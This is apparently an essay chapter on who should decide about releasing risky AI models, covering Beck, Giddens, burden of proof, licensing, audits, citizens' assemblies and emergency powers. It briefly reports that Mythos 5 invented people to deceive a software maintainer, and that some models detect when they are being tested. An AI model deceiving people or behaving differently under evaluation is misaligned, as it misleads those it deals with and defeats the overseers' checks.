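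In 1986 Beck doubted whether fear could hold people together, and asked whether it might drive them to fanaticism or make them look for scapegoats. In 2006 he warned that global risks could produce states that were both authoritarian and ineffective. Mythen thinks this is closer to what happened after the September 2001 attacks. The United States passed the Patriot Act, which widened police powers, and held prisoners at Guantánamo Bay without the usual rights. British ministers wanted companies to keep records of everyone's calls and emails, and suspicion spread from terrorists to asylum seekers.

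Fear of AI has so far strengthened national security agencies more than the United Nations. The American order of 2 June gave the NSA a new role, and the export controls that followed shut out allies too. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

The history of nuclear weapons shows that a shared danger doesn't always unite states. In 1946 the United States proposed putting atomic energy under international control. The Soviet Union refused, each side feared the other would gain an advantage, and by the mid-1980s the two countries had more than 60,000 warheads between them. Yet in 1963, a year after the Cuban missile crisis, they set up a direct line between their capitals and, with Britain, agreed to ban nuclear tests in the atmosphere. They still distrusted each other, but both had come close to a war that neither wanted, and each could detect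 the other's tests from a distance.

So whether AI unites governments depends partly on which danger they have in mind. Fear of AI as a weapon gives each government a reason to build it first, but if they fear a system escaping its developer's control, they have a reason to help each other avoid accidents, because the system might spread across borders. They could start with something like the convention that followed Chernobyl, under which countries only have to warn each other. For AI, even this would require a change at home, because a government can't warn others about an accident that a company hasn't reported to it.

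## Who should decide about AI risk?

A government that hears about a dangerous AI model in time still has to settle who gets to decide what happens to it. Beck and Giddens agreed that the people who build a technology shouldn't make such decisions alone, but they disagreed about who else should be involved. Beck wanted to give critics more rights, inside companies as well as outside, while Giddens looked to parliament. Neither left a design that applies directly to AI.

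### Beck's protected critics

At the end of *Risk Society*, Beck considers three ways to deal with the hazards that industry produces. One is to carry on as before and trust industry to fix them. He thinks this could end badly, because a government that denies risks loses people's trust when the risks come to light. With Germany's past in mind, he warns that frightened voters may then call for a "strong hand".

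Another way is to put technology under political control before companies and laboratories commit themselves. Some people had proposed "modernization parliaments", in which experts from several fields would examine plans and approve or reject them. Others wanted to copy the welfare state, with new agencies to protect nature and an insurance scheme for people whose health had suffered from pollution. Victims would no longer have to prove what had made them ill. Beck shares many of these aims but expects such schemes to create bureaucracy, obstruct research and give official scientists too much authority. He also thinks they wrongly assume that modern society has a control centre.

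Beck's own answer is to protect people who object. He wants strong, independent courts and media, and legal protection for professionals who disagree with their colleagues or employers. Engineers should be free to report the risks they see at work, and he compares this right to criticize with the right to strike. Researchers would have to debate the risks of some steps before taking them, with people from other fields taking part. Parliament would set the general legal conditions and look for consensus. He reasons that spotting a risk or a safer alternative takes technical knowledge, so outsiders can't judge a technology until insiders argue about it openly.

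Beck admits that nobody had yet worked out how such bodies would operate. He also doesn't say who makes the final decision when the critics and the company still disagree, so an AI company could protect and listen to every critic on its staff and still release the model over their objections.

Beck's position on the burden of proof is less clear. In *Risk Society*, he treats relief for victims as part of the welfare-state scheme, which he partly criticizes. By *World at Risk*, he thought existing rules on proof and accountability failed against modern dangers. He called changing them a "truly Herculean task" but didn't propose new ones in that book.

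### Giddens and the House of Lords

In his 1998 lecture, Giddens said that Britain had no institutions for monitoring technological change, and that an established public dialogue about it might have prevented the BSE crisis. He said little about how the dialogue would work. He expected it to feed into party politics, and thought that a party that could deal convincingly with these questions would do well in the years ahead.

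Giddens joined the House of Lords in 2004 and sat on its select committee on AI, which reported in April 2018. The committee thought a general law on AI would be inappropriate at that stage and preferred to rely on existing regulators. It also proposed a voluntary code with five principles: AI should serve the common good; it should be intelligible and fair; it should not weaken people's privacy or data rights; citizens should have a right to the education they need to flourish alongside it; and nobody should give an AI the autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive human beings. The following month Giddens presented the code in *The Washington Post* as a Magna Carta for the digital age.

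The report fits Giddens's earlier doubts about the precautionary principle. It appeared two months before OpenAI published its first GPT model, and it concentrated on the pressing questions of the time, such as biased decisions, data and jobs. The weakness of a voluntary code is now clear. In July 2026, Mythos 5 invented several people to deceive a software maintainer, which the code's fifth principle rules out, but the principle had no legal force. Giddens had also said that only parliamentary politics could balance competing interests, so it is slightly awkward that he did this work in an unelected chamber.

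### Who has to prove what?

*The Burden of Proof*, an undated article from Chemical Engineering and News, describes a change in who has to prove whether a product is safe. Technology used to be "innocent until proved guilty", so a product stayed on the market unless somebody showed convincingly that it did harm. Increasingly, innovators have to show that their products won't have harmful side effects, as do the makers of older products such as cars, pesticides and detergents.

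When the evidence is uncertain, the burden of proof can determine whether an AI model is released. Suppose that releasing a model would bring benefits worth $1 billion but might enable an attack that costs $100 billion. On a calculation of costs and benefits, the release is worthwhile if the chance of the attack is below 1%. If everyone knew that the chance was 0.1%, or that it was 5%, it wouldn't matter who had to prove anything. But suppose the evidence shows only that the chance lies somewhere between those two figures. Then the company releases the model if critics have to prove that the chance is above 1%, but not if the company has to prove that it is below 1%, because the same evidence is too weak to prove either claim.

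The burden of proof therefore matters most when people know least. Under manufactured uncertainty, it can easily settle the whole decision.

No company can prove that a model is safe against everything anyone might do with it, so placing a strict burden of proof on developers would amount to a ban. Legislators would have to set a standard that a careful company could meet, for example that skilled attackers had failed to get past the model's safeguards after a month of trying. Moving the burden would also transfer power from the developer to whoever judges whether the company has met the standard, and that may be an official with interests of their own.

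### One model and five ways to decide

Suppose a company has finished a model like Mythos Preview, which finds and exploits software flaws far better than anything the public can use. The company could sell it to everyone, give it to selected defenders first, or withhold it. The table compares five ways of making that decision.

| Arrangement | Who decides | On what evidence | How fast | Who can contest the result |
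| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Company discretion | The developer's managers | Mainly their own tests | Days or weeks | Nobody outside, except in court after some kinds of harm |
| Licensing, with the burden of proof on the developer | A public agency | The developer's case that the release is safe enough | Weeks to many months | The developer, and other people if the law allows it |
| Independent audit | The developer, unless the auditor has a veto | Outsiders' tests of the model and its safeguards | Weeks | The developer, and the public if the auditor publishes |
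| Citizens' assembly | People chosen by lot | Briefings and witnesses | Months | Usually nobody, once the members have gone home |
| Prohibition | The legislature, in advance | Evidence about a whole class of systems | Perhaps years to pass, then immediate | Voters and courts, but a developer can't plead that its own model is safe |

Letting each company decide is quick, and the people deciding know the model well. Anthropic made such a decision in April 2026 and probably chose sensibly. But when several companies have similar models, the least cautious one decides for everybody. Suppose five companies each have a model that is too dangerous to release, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging its model safe. If they judge independently, the chance that at least one releases its model is about 41%. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the unilateralist's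 curse.

Licensing deals with that problem, since one agency judges all five models by the same standard. The usual complaint is that it causes delay. After 1962, American drug companies had to show that new medicines were effective as well as safe, and critics said the stricter reviews caused a "drug lag" that kept good treatments from patients (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026, *The Digital Gorilla*). A standard American drug review takes about ten months. Epoch AI judged Mythos Preview to be about seven months ahead of the trend, so other developers would probably have caught up by the end of a review that long. An AI licence would have to come faster, perhaps in stages, with hospitals and power companies getting the model before the general public.

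Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues also doubt that testing and certification suit systems that adapt and generate new things, because certification assumes that somebody can specify the risks in advance. This is a fair objection to certifying a general-purpose model as safe overall, but it is weaker for hacking ability, which testers can measure reasonably well.

An audit can establish how good the model is at hacking and how well its safeguards hold, but not how much risk is acceptable or whether a bank or a hospital should get the model first, because those aren't questions of fact. Auditors also have a conflict of interest if the developers they audit pay them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid rating agencies to grade the mortgage investments they were selling, and the agencies gave their best grades to many that later collapsed. A regulator could avoid this by choosing the auditors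 itself and paying them from a levy on developers.

A citizens' assembly could not meet every time a company finished a model, but it could settle some questions in advance, such as which organizations deserve early access and how long their head start should last. An agency could then apply the answers to each new model within days.

The clearest proposal for prohibition is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. If the ban covered a model like Mythos Preview, the company could not lawfully have built it, so nobody would have to decide whether to release it.

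A ban still needs definitions and tests. The magazine *Reason* argued in November that the bill would criminalize AI that people already use. Congress could shorten the list of traits, but someone would still have to test each model for them, and some models can detect when they are being tested. Casar has since called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress. A ban would also keep a hacking model from the people who could use it to find and repair flaws like those in PHP.

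These arrangements work better in combination, because each is good at a different part of the decision. A legislature can decide which few abilities are dangerous enough to need permission, after hearing from an assembly if it wants to. Auditors can measure those abilities, an agency can put the burden of proof for them on the developer, and a court can hear complaints. This is fairly close to Beck's idea that politics should set general conditions and leave room for critics, but it gives the agency the final decision, which Beck didn't assign to anyone.

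### Experiments in public participation

Public participation in AI has produced some encouraging results but has given the public hardly any power. In 2023, Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project ran an exercise in which participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on them. In tests, an experimental model trained on the resulting principles did about as well at language and mathematics as one trained on Anthropic's own principles, and it showed less social bias. However, the researchers decided how to merge and word the public's principles.

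| Experiment | Who took part | Did it bind a company? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's public constitution, 2023 | About 1,000 Americans | No |
| Meta's forum on generative AI, 2023 | 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States | No |
| People's Panel on AI, Britain, 2023 | 11 people, who attended events around the Bletchley summit | No |
| Belgian citizens' panel on AI, 2024 | 60 people, over three weekends | No, it advised politicians |
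| OpenAI's survey on its Model Spec, 2025 | About 1,000 people | No |

Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab also organized a joint forum on AI agents in late 2025 for several companies, including Meta and Oracle. Asking one group of the public about a whole industry was a step forward, but the companies still decided what to do with the answers.

The only vote that could have bound a large technology company was not about AI. From 2009, Facebook (now Meta) let users vote on some of its policies and promised to obey the result if 30% of active users took part. In December 2012, about 669,000 people voted, and 88% of them opposed a set of changes that included abolishing the votes. Facebook had about a billion users, so turnout was below 0.1%, and the company went ahead with the changes. Low turnout did doom the scheme, as Frazier (2026) says in *Earning a Social License for Transformative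 AI*, but Facebook's threshold also required about 300 million people to vote.

Governments don't always keep such promises either. In 2019 President Emmanuel Macron asked 150 randomly chosen French citizens for ways to cut greenhouse gases, and said he would put their proposals forward "without filter". The government dropped or weakened many of the 149 proposals, and the members later gave its response an average mark of 3.3 out of 10. Ireland's citizens' assembly on abortion had no binding power, but it had more effect because a binding referendum followed, in which about 66% of voters agreed to remove the constitutional ban.

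### A council to choose constitutions

Frazier proposes giving citizens real influence over AI constitutions, the documents that set out how AI models should behave. A People's AI Constitution Council of 100 randomly selected Americans would serve for two years after a three-month briefing. They would choose three constitutions from candidates submitted by frontier developers, research organizations, and members of the public who collected 100,000 signatures. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that tests models, would analyse the candidates and could recall the council if changes in AI made an existing constitution inadequate.

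A company that wanted federal contracts would have to train a model on one of the three. Frazier expects few companies to refuse and give up the contracts, and thinks other customers would come to prefer approved models too.

It is uncertain how much pressure this would create. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. The full amount of one contract is about 1.5% of OpenAI's reported revenue that year, so most of the pressure would have to come from the effect on other customers.

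A random council of 100 would represent large groups fairly well, but a minority that makes up 1% of the population would have more than a one-in-three chance of having no member at all. Experts from government and industry would also prepare the briefing, which would give the companies some influence over the people meant to check them.

The larger limitation is that a constitution covers how a model should behave, not whether a company should build or release it. Even if the council had chosen a constitution that forbids a model to help criminals hack, Anthropic would still have decided alone who got Mythos Preview.

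### The right to contest a decision

Most of these schemes ask people for their views before a company decides. Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, argue that people also need ways to challenge decisions afterwards. Nobody can define the public interest once and for all, and people keep finding new uses for a general-purpose model, so any early consultation will leave out some of the people the model affects. The possibility of a challenge also gives a company a reason to pay attention to those people from the start.

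They identify three conditions. People must be able to organize, because a lone user rarely has the money or knowledge to take on a developer. The power to make a decision must be separate from the power to review it. And challengers need information that doesn't come only from the company. A hospital that Anthropic had left off its list for Mythos Preview could satisfy the first condition through a hospital association. It would also need an independent body to hear its complaint, and test results from someone other than Anthropic.

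Cohen and Suzor don't want every decision open to everyone, and they accept that some protest will always happen outside official channels. In San Francisco, for example, activists have disabled driverless cars by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. But where there is no official channel, only people with a lot of time and energy can object.

Contestability fills part of the gap in Beck's proposal, because it gives critics a place to bring their objections. It works best for decisions that a company can reverse. Anthropic could add a hospital to its list the day after losing an appeal. But nobody could recall an open-weight model once people had downloaded it, so challenges to that kind of release have to be heard beforehand.

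### Ignorance, speed and secrecy

An old objection to democratic control of technology is that most people don't understand it. Erman and Furendal, in *The Democratization of Global AI Governance and the Role of Tech Companies*, describe a common view that AI is too complex and politics too cumbersome for elected officials to regulate it without doing more harm than good. They accept that governments may need expert advice. But many of the experts work for the companies, and advising on how a model works is different from deciding what risks other people should run.

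The American system for allocating donated kidneys shows that lay people can contribute to a technical decision. In *Voices in the Code* (2022), David Robinson describes how doctors, scientists, patients and donors' families argued over the algorithm that ranks patients. One early idea was to maximize the years of life gained from each kidney, which would have favoured the young. Patients didn't need to understand the statistics to say whether that was fair, and the participants eventually reached a compromise that most of them could accept.

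It took them about ten years, however, and an AI company may release several new models in one year. This raises the objection that public participation is too slow. General rules agreed in advance help, and so would a temporary hold that an agency can impose at once. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues cite research showing that regulators concentrate on the later stages of an AI system's life, when developers have already made the main design choices. Public participation will always seem too slow if it only begins at that stage.

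Secrecy is a better reason to keep people out, because the evidence that a model is dangerous may include instructions for an attack, but most arguments about release don't depend on those details. An assembly can discuss who should get a hacking model first without seeing any software flaws. When the details matter, a court can hear them in private, with someone to argue the other side. Since 2015, the American court that approves secret surveillance has had a panel of outside advisers who are eligible for access to classified information and can argue for privacy.

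### Foreign rivals

Opponents of regulation also warn that strict rules will drive AI companies abroad or let another country win. Vice President Vance said in Paris that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety". But a country can apply its rules to any company that sells there, wherever the company is based, which weakens the threat to move.

The argument about losing a race is stronger, but it applies mainly to prohibition. A company that holds back a release can still improve its model, use it in its own research or, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, give it to the country's own defenders. A ban on building such models would prevent all three, and a rival government might ignore the ban or only pretend to join it. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly expanded its programme. Unlike a licence for releases, a ban therefore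 needs a way to check that other countries comply.

### Participation without power

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Hahrie Han make almost the opposite complaint, that much of the discussion about AI and democracy leaves out power. In *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow*, a post about their joint work, Farrell takes OpenAI's 2023 call for experiments in democracy as an example. OpenAI invited representative groups to discuss matters such as how a chatbot should treat public figures, but not who decides on new releases or who gets the money. It also said the results would not be binding, at least for now.

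Farrell doesn't think this is merely cynical. Many engineers sincerely like the idea of a small group that resembles the whole population, because assembling one looks like the kind of problem they know how to solve. But such a group only provides information about what the public might think. The public didn't authorize its members, can't hold them to account, and may not learn what they decided before they disperse. The company gets credit for consulting people about questions it would prefer not to answer itself.

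Cohen and Suzor find similar problems. Studies suggest that commercial AI developers usually ask the public for quick reactions to narrow questions, late in the process. An assembly's search for consensus can also hide that somebody lost.

Farrell and Han have more faith in lasting groups with interests of their own, such as parties, unions and patients' associations, which have to bargain with opponents they will meet again. This is closer to Giddens's view of parliament than to most of the experiments. It also explains why the kidney debate worked, since the patients and families had a stake in the result and stayed involved for longer than three weekends. But people who will suffer from a technology that doesn't exist yet are hard to organize, and a random assembly at least includes some of them.

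Readers can spot most empty participation by asking whether the group can discuss the release of a model and whether the company has to do anything if the group says no. None of the AI experiments in the table requires the company to act on a no. Frazier's council would require this, at least of companies that want federal contracts, but it could not discuss the release of a model.

### Emergency powers

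A government can also use AI risk to take more power than it needs. Beck thought not-knowing made this likely. Voters expect the state to protect them from dangers nobody can measure, and a politician who does too little before a disaster will suffer much more than one who does too much. The Commerce Department's order against Anthropic in June 2026 may have been justified, but it shows how quickly an official can act on evidence that outsiders can't examine.

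The strongest argument against putting the whole burden of proof on the developer is that an official who doesn't have to prove anything can block a company for any reason. One solution is to shift the burden over time. An agency could stop a release for 30 days on reasonable suspicion, but to block it for longer, the agency would have to publish its reasons, leaving out dangerous details, and persuade a court. This would protect the public in the first weeks, when people know least, without letting an official block a release indefinitely on suspicion alone.

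### Does anyone need the public's consent?

Some of these proposals follow almost directly from the theory of risk society. If the builders of a technology tend to overlook its side effects, anyone who wants fewer disasters has a reason to protect critics, pay for outside tests and keep powers separate. But this argument is about getting better decisions, so it would support leaving the decision to a company if that company turned out to judge the danger better than everybody else.

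Beck's description of how some people decide and others suffer doesn't prove that anyone is wronged. The claim that people should have a say in the risks they run, even when somebody else would decide well for them, needs a separate moral premise. Beck seems to have known this, since the first question he asked about his own critical theory in 2009 was what its criticism was based on.

Beck gives one answer in his essay *Politics in Risk Society*, which describes the ecological crisis as a legalized violation of citizens' rights to life and freedom from bodily harm. He cites in support Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century defender of strong government, who nevertheless thought people could disobey a state that denied them food, air or medicine. Taken strictly, a right like this would give everyone a veto over any risk to their body, and nobody could drive a car. The philosopher Sven Ove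 Hansson has suggested a more workable version, in which exposing someone to a risk is acceptable only if the exposure is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Traffic plausibly meets this condition for drivers and pedestrians. It is much harder to argue that an AI company's gamble with human survival meets it, unless the benefits are very large and widely shared.

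Erman and Furendal start from democracy instead, which they understand as giving the people affected by a decision a direct or indirect say in it on equal terms. The two premises can conflict. If 60% of voters agreed to let companies build a superintelligence, the democratic premise would probably allow it, while a strict right to bodily safety would still protect the other 40%. Someone who starts from democracy should therefore favour a legislature or an assembly, while the right to bodily safety gives a better reason to favour prohibition.

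On the democratic premise, good behavior doesn't give a company the authority to decide. Erman and Furendal say that technology companies can strengthen democratic values such as transparency, but can't decide on other people's behalf because nobody has authorized them to. Elected governments could give that authority to an independent body, much as the Geneva Conventions give the Red Cross a mandate. An AI auditor appointed by a legislature would therefore have authority that one hired by Anthropic lacks, even if both ran the same tests.

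The democratic premise also cannot be fully met by any national arrangement. About 4% of the world's population lives in the United States. A hospital in Kenya that runs the same vulnerable software as one in Ohio would have had no say in the decision about Mythos Preview, whether Anthropic, a federal agency, an assembly or Congress had made it.
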